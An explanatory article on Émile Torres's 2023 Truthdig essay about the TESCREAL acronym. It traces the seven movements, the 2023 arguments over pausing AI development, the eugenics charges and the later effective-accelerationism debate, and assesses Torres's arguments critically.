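# Émile P. Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay on TESCREAL and the common ideology behind AI doom and AI utopia

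## Where the label came from, up to spring 2023

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it while writing an academic paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Both use it for what they regard as a single set of beliefs about technology and the human future. In June 2023 Torres explained the word to a general audience in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay in the online magazine Truthdig, and argued that people who expect artificial intelligence to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone share one worldview. Both groups mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people.

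### Torres and Gebru

For about the first ten years of their career, Torres belonged to the movements they now criticise. They identified as a transhumanist, an effective altruist and a longtermist, and wrote mostly about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Their 2017 book *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* introduces that field. They also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, whose open letter on AI is discussed below. Torres then broke with all three movements and became a persistent critic, particularly of longtermism, while writing a doctoral thesis on the history and ethics of human extinction. They still thought AI could be dangerous, and in August 2022 The Washington Post ran an article by them under the headline "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind".

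Gebru came to the subject from inside the AI industry. She researches algorithmic bias and co-founded the group Black in AI. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), she was co-lead of Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020, when she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

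At a public Truthdig conversation in 2023, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two described how they came to work together. Gebru recalled an acquaintance who, more than ten years earlier, had come back from an Effective Altruism conference and told her that preventing a superintelligence that wants to wipe us out matters more than anything else, even if the chance of building one is minute, because so many people will live in the future. Gebru found this ridiculous, and she could ignore it because the people who talked that way were then on the fringe of her field. By 2023, she said, they were at the forefront of its funding and its largest companies, and she felt that they were keeping her from doing her job.

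So she approached Torres about a paper on how eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children, had influenced the drive to build AGI. Whenever their draft mentioned someone like the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, and so on. They had to do the same for each person they named, so Torres proposed a single acronym to cover all of these movements and beliefs.

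### The seven movements

The letters follow, roughly, the order in which the movements appeared from the late 1980s on.

*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to remake the human body and mind, to the point of producing "posthumans" with indefinite lifespans, far greater intelligence or entirely new senses, such as echolocation. Nobody in this dispute contests the definition. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which attacks the label, gives almost the same one and also uses the example of echolocation. The idea is older than the organised movement. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early proponent, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, a connection Torres emphasises. Transhumanism's modern form dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, after genetic engineering and talk of nanotechnology had let people imagine altering humans directly instead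 of breeding them over generations.

*Extropianism* was the first organised version. It centred on the Extropy Institute, which Max More founded, and a mailing list where several people who later became prominent met. Extropians professed values such as "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation". The movement is mostly defunct, but Torres keeps its letter in the acronym because the later movements inherited so much from it.

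*Singularitarianism* is a form of transhumanism that focuses on the Singularity, the event when technological change outruns human comprehension. In the most influential version, the cause is an "intelligence explosion". An AI system would become good enough at designing AI to improve itself, the improved system would do the same, and soon it would be as far above people in intelligence as people are above cockroaches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian writer, expects intelligence eventually to spread through the matter of the universe.

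Torres and Gebru use *cosmism* to mean the programme that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which a Globaia timeline dates to 2010. They don't mean the Russian cosmism of the late nineteenth century. Goertzel foresees people merging with machines, uploading their minds and eventually engineering spacetime itself. Torres also credits him with giving AGI its name. If 2010 is the right date for modern cosmism, its letter is out of chronological order, because the next movement in the acronym already existed.

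*Rationalism* here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study how to reason and decide better. Yudkowsky had been part of the Extropian scene with Bostrom and had once looked forward to the singularity. By Torres's account, he grew more anxious about it in the early 2000s, as he came to think it might destroy humanity instead of creating a paradise.

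*Effective Altruism* applies a similar outlook to ethics. Its adherents, including its co-founder, the philosopher William MacAskill, try to work out how a given sum of money or a given career can do the most good. They usually compare options by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a one per cent chance of saving a thousand lives is worth as much as the certainty of saving ten. Such calculations led to the well-known advice to take a lucrative job in finance and give the money away. Sam Bankman-Fried followed that advice after a conversation with MacAskill. He later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its collapse led to fraud charges against him.

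*Longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, grew out of Effective Altruism in the 2010s. The word dates from 2017. Longtermists argue that humanity could last another billion years on Earth and far longer in space, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Anything that affects whether those people exist, or how well they live, would therefore affect more lives than something that affects only the present. Torres points out that people were working on existential risk for these reasons well before anyone called them longtermists.

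The same few people were involved in several of the movements that TESCREAL names. Bostrom can be linked to more of its letters than anyone else. He was a transhumanist and an Extropian in the 1990s and later co-founded longtermism, and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. At the Truthdig event, Torres said that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanism, and that about a year later he widened the definition to include utilitarian considerations, meaning the total happiness or other value that a catastrophe would forfeit. Yudkowsky links the Extropians to LessWrong, and Goertzel is a former Extropian. MacAskill belongs to both Effective Altruism and longtermism, and Torres also counts him as an advocate of transhumanism. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early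 in the AI company DeepMind and helped to found two organisations that study existential risk.

This is good evidence that the movements share a history, but weaker evidence of what their members believe, because it comes from the careers of founders and donors, who are the most likely to be involved in more than one movement.

### The word gets into print

Gebru presented the material before the paper was public. She spoke about the dangers of AGI at Stanford on 15 February 2023 and at Middlebury College on 24 April. Ellingwood's notes from the Middlebury talk, in *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures* (2023), give its subject as eugenics and the promise of utopia through AGI, which is nearly word for word the paper's title. Torres had set out the acronym in a Twitter thread in March.

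Journalists picked up the label within weeks. On 27 April, Business Insider published a long profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that mentioned the term. On 1 May, The Washington Spectator published an article devoted to TESCREAL by Dave Troy, who presented it as the set of "weird ideologies" behind Silicon Valley's turn to the right. Anjana Ahuja followed in the Financial Times on 10 May with a column urging readers to examine the beliefs of technology's leading figures. Gebru's institute, DAIR, still recommends the column as a short introduction on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. When the essay came out on 15 June, the label had been in the press for seven weeks, but the academic paper behind it was still unpublished, so readers of those articles had to take the scholarly case for the grouping largely on trust.

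### The quarrel over AI in spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and an argument about whether to keep building such systems began at once with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, although Yudkowsky, writing on the 29th, said it was published that day. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to agree on safety protocols that independent auditors could check. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

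The letter does not fit neatly into any single ideology. Its drafters warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, but promised a "flourishing future with AI" if people went carefully. Tallinn and Elon Musk signed, but so did the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry's claims. The first footnote cites the paper on language models over which Gebru had left Google. Another gives eugenics as an example of a technology that society has already paused. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that researchers cited in the letter were attacking it. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 31,810.

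Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, that one that doesn't care will use the world's resources for its own ends, and that nobody would survive a first failure to learn from it. He thought solving the problem might take decades. He said OpenAI planned to have a future AI do this work, and that hearing this should be enough to make any sensible person panic.

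His proposal for enforcement has often been misreported. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, would shut down. Every GPU sold would be tracked, and a legal limit on the computing power allowed for training would fall over time as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was found to be building a cluster, he wrote, the countries inside it should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

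Yudkowsky did not propose a nuclear attack. In a note of 31 March, he explained that he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after a conventional strike on its datacentre, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that striking a country that had not signed any agreement would be extraordinary, cited Israel's 1981 raid on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. Torres's Truthdig essay says that Yudkowsky endorsed military strikes even at the risk of thermonuclear war, which is a fair summary of what he wrote.

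The reasons Yudkowsky gave readers matter as much to the question of a common ideology as the airstrikes do. He wrote about his partner's grief that a child named Nina, who had just lost her first tooth, might not live to grow up. He mentioned neither space settlement nor the trillions of people who might one day exist, and a reader with no interest in either could accept his whole argument. That does not settle what Yudkowsky himself cares about, and Torres quotes other remarks of his that do look to a future in space.

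On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) lists AI company leaders among the signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three was proposing to stop developing AI.

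The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered the alarm a week later, on 6 June, with a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words on the website of his firm, a16z (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He wrote that AI would not destroy the world and might save it. Human intelligence, he argued, had produced everything from medicine to higher living standards, so machines that augment it would improve all of those things, and developing them was "a moral obligation". He also argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment, because higher productivity lowers prices and people spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. AI, he wrote, "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", and he called the idea that it might decide to kill us a "category error", since it is mathematics and code and has no goals.

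That last argument does not address Yudkowsky's. He had written in TIME that the danger depends only on AI being a powerful system that searches hard for ways to bring about some outcome, not on whether it is conscious. Andreessen also listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the doomers' demands, more than two months after Yudkowsky had rejected that reading. Andreessen wrote that the people worried about AI risk had become a cult of the old millenarian kind, which awaits the end of the world and a purified world after it.

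Andreessen had no more patience for Gebru's side of the field. In his manifesto he listed "AI ethicists" alongside safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers", and he treated concern about algorithmic bias as a pretext for censorship. The quarrel therefore had at least three sides, and Gebru's was at odds with both of the others. Even so, Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList" and an AI accelerationist, meaning someone who wants AI built fast and with little regulation. It is hard to tell how much of that was a joke.

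## The essay of June 2023 and its argument

Torres mentions Andreessen's Twitter profile in the first paragraph of the Truthdig essay. If Andreessen and Yudkowsky are both TESCREALists, the word covers a man who thinks AI will save the world and a man who thinks it will kill everyone in it, and Torres has to explain how. The explanation has four steps:

1. The seven movements share a picture of the future, in which people enjoy radical abundance, re-engineer themselves, become immortal and fill space with trillions of posthumans.
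2. The most direct way to reach that future is to build a superintelligent AGI.
3. As AGI came to look closer, some of the people who wanted it began to fear that it would turn on its creators and destroy both humanity and the future they had hoped for.
4. Doomers, accelerationists and the moderates between them therefore disagree about how large the risk is and how fast to go, but they agree about the goal.

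Torres counts the Future of Life Institute, with its call for a six-month pause, among the moderates.

The essay also describes the shared picture as a religion for atheists. People who missed the hope religion had offered invented a heaven they could build in this world, with eternal life and even a kind of resurrection. The company Alcor freezes the dead in case someone later learns to revive them, and Bostrom is a customer. AGI takes the place of God, and an AGI that goes wrong takes the place of a demon, the word Musk used for it. The comparison shows how someone could go from hope to terror without changing their mind about what AGI could do.

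The third step has the dates wrong. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator to do it, killing the person who asked. The correction helps Torres's argument, though, because it shows that a leading transhumanist was describing the posthuman future and the AI catastrophe in the same paper twenty years before ChatGPT.

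Torres writes that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but considers the TESCREAL bundle a "no less integral" part of the picture.

### The case for a single bundle

Torres compares the movements to a conurbation, a group of towns that have grown together until their borders are impossible to find. Transhumanism is the "backbone", and Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on it. Transhumanists then developed Rationalism, Rationalists who turned to ethics developed Effective Altruism, and effective altruists who noticed how many people might live in the future developed longtermism. Many of the same people took part at each stage, as the careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky show.

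Effective Altruism fits this family tree less well than the others, as Torres's own writing shows. *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer Torres wrote for the same Truthdig series, traces the movement's altruism to a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer, who asked why a child starving on the other side of the world should have less of a claim on us than a child drowning in a nearby pond. In the 2000s MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord began to investigate which charities do the most with a given sum. Some effective altruists came across Bostrom's work on the far future only around the end of that decade. On this account the movement started outside the transhumanist line and partly joined it later, so someone who donates money for malaria nets may not have been influenced by the Extropians at all.

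Torres also bases the argument on the claim that people in these movements believe they are saving the world. The evidence is a few remarks and the grand names of two organizations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. MacAskill advised people who want to save the world to work on Wall Street instead of for a charity. Luke Muehlhauser, a former colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers must save the world.

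These movements do have the trait, but so do missionaries and climate campaigners. The world these movements want to save could set them apart, since Torres says it is "the world to come, utopia". Bostrom's paper supports this reading of him. He counts extinction as an existential catastrophe, but also what he calls a "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. This would be a catastrophe by his classification even if humanity survived for as long as the Earth did. Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*, writing that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

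Torres calls influence perhaps the most important feature of the bundle. Musk shared a paper by Bostrom, commenting that it was likely the most important ever written, and called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Altman put $180 million into a company aiming to prolong life, and he signed up with Nectome, which preserves brains in the hope that someone will later upload them to a computer. This influence is a good reason to care what these people believe, but it has no bearing on whether the seven movements are one thing, because seven separate movements could be just as influential.

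### Eugenics

The essay belongs to a Truthdig series on eugenics, and Torres treats eugenics as a further reason to see the TESCREAL ideologies as a single bundle. The term "eugenics" covers two quite different accusations here.

In Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, Torres explains that the old eugenicists had to change who had children across a whole population, and governments used force to do it. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will. Genetic engineering would let parents choose their children's traits within a single generation and without state coercion, which is why its defenders call the practice "liberal" eugenics. Torres classifies transhumanism, which would also alter living adults, as one version of it, and doubts that the old and new kinds of eugenics would differ much in practice.

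The other charge is prejudice. *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the opening article of the Truthdig series, discusses an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. When he learned that Torres had found the email, he apologised and called the slur repulsive, but he left it to others to debate whether genes play any role in such differences. Torres also describes a preoccupation with IQ among effective altruists. The June essay cites a former member's report that leaders of the movement tested a scheme for ranking people in which anyone with an IQ below 120 lost points.

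Torres's main evidence from a published work is a passage headed "'Dysgenic' pressures" in Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom lists, as a possible existential risk, that less intellectually talented people might have more children than the talented until humanity evolved into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres quotes this but not the next three paragraphs, in which Bostrom largely discounts the risk. Bostrom notes that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, and that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence. In any case, he says, human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments make the question moot.

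The essay makes Bostrom seem far more worried than he was. But the lines it omits don't refute the classification, since one of his answers to a supposed decline in intelligence is for parents to select their children's genes. He returned to the subject in 2017, when he and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, citing papers from the 1970s and 1980s.

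The charges of eugenics and prejudice need different evidence. Transhumanism is liberal eugenics by definition, whatever its adherents think about race. The World Transhumanist Association, in a document that Bostrom mostly wrote, condemned the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejected their "racialist and classist assumptions". Even Huxley came to think in the 1930s that eugenicists should reject racism. The evidence of prejudice concerns particular people, and Torres acknowledges that not every effective altruist or longtermist shares such views. Several of the movements do share an interest in raising human ability by biological means. For instance, MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability could keep research going if the population shrank. But many philosophers with no stake in AGI also defend liberal eugenics, so this interest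 does little to distinguish the seven movements from anyone else.

### From large numbers to living people

Torres's case that the ideology is dangerous rests on expected-value reasoning. The essay quotes a calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives, most of them digital. He supposes that this estimate has only a one per cent chance of being right, and calculates the value of cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

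- A one per cent chance of 10^52 lives is 10^50 expected lives.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20.
- The reduction in risk is therefore worth 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom, however, says it is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20. This figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. It would be correct if the future held 10^42 lives instead of 10^52. Torres did not introduce the mistake, since the same words appear on page 19 of Bostrom's paper, as quoted in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a forum post by a reader who could not reproduce the result either.

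An error of that size would invalidate an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it makes no difference here because 10^20 lives is already more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. That should worry anyone who uses the method, since almost no harm to people alive today could change the result.

Bostrom's paper also contains a more modest estimate, which Torres omits. The philosopher David Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, his series on how such estimates have become inflated, with this version. It excludes space colonisation and digital minds but still gives 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 10^8 (100 million) lives, and this time the arithmetic is right. A longtermist can therefore reach very large numbers by counting only ordinary people on Earth, so the argument for protecting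 the future does not depend on wanting the future that Torres describes.

Torres had been drawing out the consequences of such numbers for two years. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), they imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10^23 people who might one day live in our supercluster of galaxies. That percentage comes to ten billion people, so a longtermist who only considers how many people benefit should choose them over the billion in poverty. In *Against longtermism*, Torres called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", arguing that putting humanity's potential above everything else makes harm to actual people more likely.

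The Truthdig version compares 1.3 billion people in poverty with 10^58 possible digital people. Torres says this reasoning implies that we should protect the future even "at the cost of neglecting or harming current-day people". Neglect follows fairly directly if a possible person counts as much as a living one and a tiny probability is taken at face value. Harm requires the further premise that a large enough total benefit can override anyone's rights. Torres raises this premise only as a conditional, asking what would be ruled out if the ends can sometimes justify the means and the end is a utopia of astronomical value.

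It is unclear how many longtermists accept even the premises of the argument for neglect. In the primer, Torres distinguishes moderate longtermism, which holds that the far future is one key priority, from radical longtermism, which holds that nothing matters more. Only the radical view leads to the choice about the billion poor. MacAskill defends the moderate view in his book, though he told a Vox reporter that he was sympathetic to the radical one and thought it was probably right.

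To show that the attitude is more than hypothetical, Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst catastrophes so far, including both world wars and AIDS, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom's sentence begins by calling such events tragic for the people immediately affected, and a little earlier he insists that calling a disaster survivable does not make it acceptable. Restoring this context makes him sound less callous, but he still ranks these catastrophes as minor on the scale of all life, and Torres objects to that ranking.

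### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Early in the essay, Torres defines a TESCREAList as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". Much later, Torres writes that we should define the word as "anyone who’s linked to more than one of these ideologies", and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. The later definition lowers the minimum from four of the seven ideologies to two, and it requires only a link to them, which is a much weaker condition than endorsement.

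Even two letters are easier to reach than they seem, because the letters overlap. If singularitarianism and cosmism are variations of transhumanism, as Torres says, anyone who holds either of them is already linked to two letters. The same is true of nearly anyone who came to longtermism through Effective Altruism. In the essay, Torres calls Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency millionaire, a TESCREAList and offers no evidence except that he largely funded the Future of Life Institute.

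Altman meets the loose definition, but the essay doesn't show that he meets the strict one. Torres links him to transhumanism through his interest in brain preservation and longer life, and to longtermism through his remark that "galaxies are indeed at risk", while granting that Altman has questioned the movement's "branding". A third link came later, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted him as saying that we are now in the singularity and that he had been waiting for it his whole life. By then AI systems were automating parts of AI research, so "singularity" partly described what was happening.

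Torres concludes that a "fundamentalist belief" in advanced technology as the route to utopia unites doomers, moderates and accelerationists. Because this is a claim about what people believe, it requires the strict definition. Someone who came under the label through a donation or an old mailing list may not hold that belief. The loose definition covers most of the influential people in AI, and Torres then attributes to them convictions that only the strict definition would guarantee.

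### A common past, a common ideal and a common cause

Torres's statement that TESCREAL lies behind the whole debate can mean that the two sides share a history, that they want the same future, or that the ideology caused the AGI race and the prophecies of doom. The essay supports some of these claims much better than others.

Despite the doubts about Effective Altruism's origins, the shared history is well established, at least for the leading figures. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel came out of the same Extropian circle.

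The essay's best evidence for a shared ideal is a Twitter reply by Yudkowsky. Asked how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors, close enough together and with enough food, to form a viable breeding population, because then "there’s still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post, worried that people would take it as advocating a nuclear first strike. The reply supports Torres's argument because Yudkowsky, asked about a catastrophe that might kill nearly everyone, gave space settlement as his reason for wanting survivors, as Torres's account of longtermism would predict. Preferring nuclear war to extinction is not itself evidence of that ideal, since any outcome with survivors means fewer deaths than one in which everyone dies.

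Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker, Farrell (2025) writes that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Torres quotes the hope of Andreessen, an accelerationist, that AI will help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". Even Brennan, who attacks the TESCREAL label, thinks the concept is at its best when used to point out the philosophy underlying such conversations.

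Yudkowsky and Andreessen want similar things, but Torres draws the evidence from a few prominent writers, so it does not extend to everyone who fears AI. It also does not show that Yudkowsky's case against AGI depends on a future in space, since his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, makes the case without one. Torres explains Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war by the loss of that future, but the deaths of people now alive would be reason enough.

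The most ambitious of the three claims is that the ideology caused the race to AGI. Torres calls the ideology "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind are trying to build AGI, and writes that little of what is happening in AI makes sense without it. As evidence, Torres cites Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind and the enthusiasms of Musk, Altman and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who personally hired Kurzweil.

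Torres could have strengthened this case by citing Altman, who tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic and may have been exaggerating, but part of his account has independent support. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped the company make contact with the investor Peter Thiel.

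All of this concerns how the companies began, when AGI was a fringe idea with no product to sell. Ideology explains that period well, but it explains the billions that came afterwards much less well. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, Fear and Money*, report that the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it, and that distrust between them then drove an escalating competition. Such rivalry can continue among people who have no interest in immortality. By August 2026, Axios reported, a company pursuing self-improving AI had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and its investors needed only to expect a return. Torres acknowledges the profit motive but offers no way to tell how much of the race would remain without the ideology.

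The bundle is worse at explaining why some people predict doom. Goertzel shares Yudkowsky's Extropian past, but in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a response to a later book by Yudkowsky, he dismisses most of the book's ideas as misguided and contrasts his own decades of building AGI systems with Yudkowsky's decades of warning against them. If both men came from the same background, that background cannot explain why one of them expects extinction. They disagree about whether anyone can control a machine much more intelligent than its makers, and Torres's essay contains no argument on that question.

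## How the claim was extended and taken up, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within a week. Many journalists explained this as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow progress toward AGI, and accelerationists, who wanted to speed it up. Torres replied in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the two camps have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres wrote that on a map of ideologies five feet across, they would be about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, Gebru's field, which studies the harm AI does now.

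### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was then about eighteen months old. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the May 2022 tweet in which Guillaume Verdon, the founder of an AI company, introduced it under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos".

Verdon starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that entropy, or disorder, will rise until it reaches a maximum. He borrows a speculative idea from the MIT physicist Jeremy England, that life arose because living things help this process along by turning usable energy into unusable energy. Intelligent creatures do so more effectively. Unlike England, Verdon extends the idea to companies, to capitalism as a whole and finally to a civilisation spread across galaxies, which would use up more energy than anything before it. He concludes that people should do what the universe "wants", which in practice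 means climbing the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He argues that AGI is probably the best way to climb it, so people have an obligation to build it. Torres objects that even if the universe tends towards greater entropy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help.

Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Most accelerationists are also libertarians, who would oppose regulation even if the risk were real. They think the best way to protect against a dangerous AGI is to have many good ones.

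Torres nevertheless finds a counterpart in e/acc for every letter except the R for Rationalism. Verdon looks forward to a "technocapital singularity", describes augmenting humans with machines as a "transhumanist path forward", admits to "pinches of cosmism" and named his company Extropic, after the Extropians' favourite word. The "effective" in effective accelerationism is a play on Effective Altruism. Like the longtermists, Verdon wants civilisation to be as large as possible and regards stagnation as a grave danger. Torres would not add a letter for e/acc, just as there is no D for "doomer", because both are variants of the bundle, with e/acc optimistic about AGI and the doomers cautious.

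The best evidence for this comes from the cautious side. Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that the term for someone who is e/acc about everything except weapons and surveillance is "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except human-level AI. Yudkowsky's institute was itself founded to accelerate progress towards AI.

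The two camps' goals are harder to reconcile. Torres grants that e/acc aims to maximise energy use while longtermists aim to maximise value, which might mean total pleasurable experience, but replies that using a lot of energy might be the best way to produce a lot of value. If an AGI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, however, that would be a success in terms of energy use, but Bostrom counts the replacement of people by unconscious machines as an existential catastrophe. Verdon avoids the problem by saying that e/acc also wants to spread "the light of consciousness", but nothing in his thermodynamics requires consciousness. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes an early e/acc website that instead promised to preserve "the light of technocapital". The camps therefore disagree about what counts as a disaster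 as well as how likely one is.

Torres also concedes that Effective Altruism is a broad movement, many of whose members have little interest in AGI, so "longtermism" would be a more accurate name for e/acc's opponents. Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes the phrase "more or less identical" on its TESCREAL page as a comparison with Effective Altruism but omits this concession.

### The paper in First Monday

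The paper for which Torres had coined the acronym came out on 14 April 2024, ten months after the essay, in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. In *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

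In the paper, Gebru and Torres trace all the movements back to eugenics, which the essay had given as one of several reasons for grouping them. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who argued that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers encouraged people they considered fit to have more children (positive eugenics) and tried to stop others from having any (negative eugenics). This wave declined in the 1970s, and the second followed in the 1990s with genetic engineering. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres regard the TESCREAL bundle as an example of the second wave and doubt that it has abandoned the prejudices of the first.

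Descent from Galton proves little by itself, since he also introduced correlation and regression, statistical methods that many people who aren't eugenicists use every day. The argument also depends on the claim that his attitudes survive among the people building AGI. As evidence, Gebru and Torres cite statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray (a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence), and the community's interest in IQ. Like the evidence in Torres's earlier articles, this is limited because it concerns particular people.

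The paper's main addition is an engineering argument. Engineers test a product's safety against a description of what it is for, and AGI has no such description. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated website based on the paper, quotes four definitions that describe four different machines. OpenAI's is about outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", while another describes an algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do any task, so Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and conclude that they are inherently unsafe.

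One of Gebru and Torres's examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users got the public demo to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew it after three days. They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language.

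An engineer could accept all of this without having heard of Galton. The step from "nobody can test it completely" to "it is unsafe" is doubtful, because a tester can check a general system for particular dangers without listing everything people might use it for. AI companies now do this, testing mainly for help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of human control. These tests miss dangers the testers have not thought of and harms they do not count as dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most companies' safety frameworks set no threshold at which racial discrimination would trigger safeguards, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

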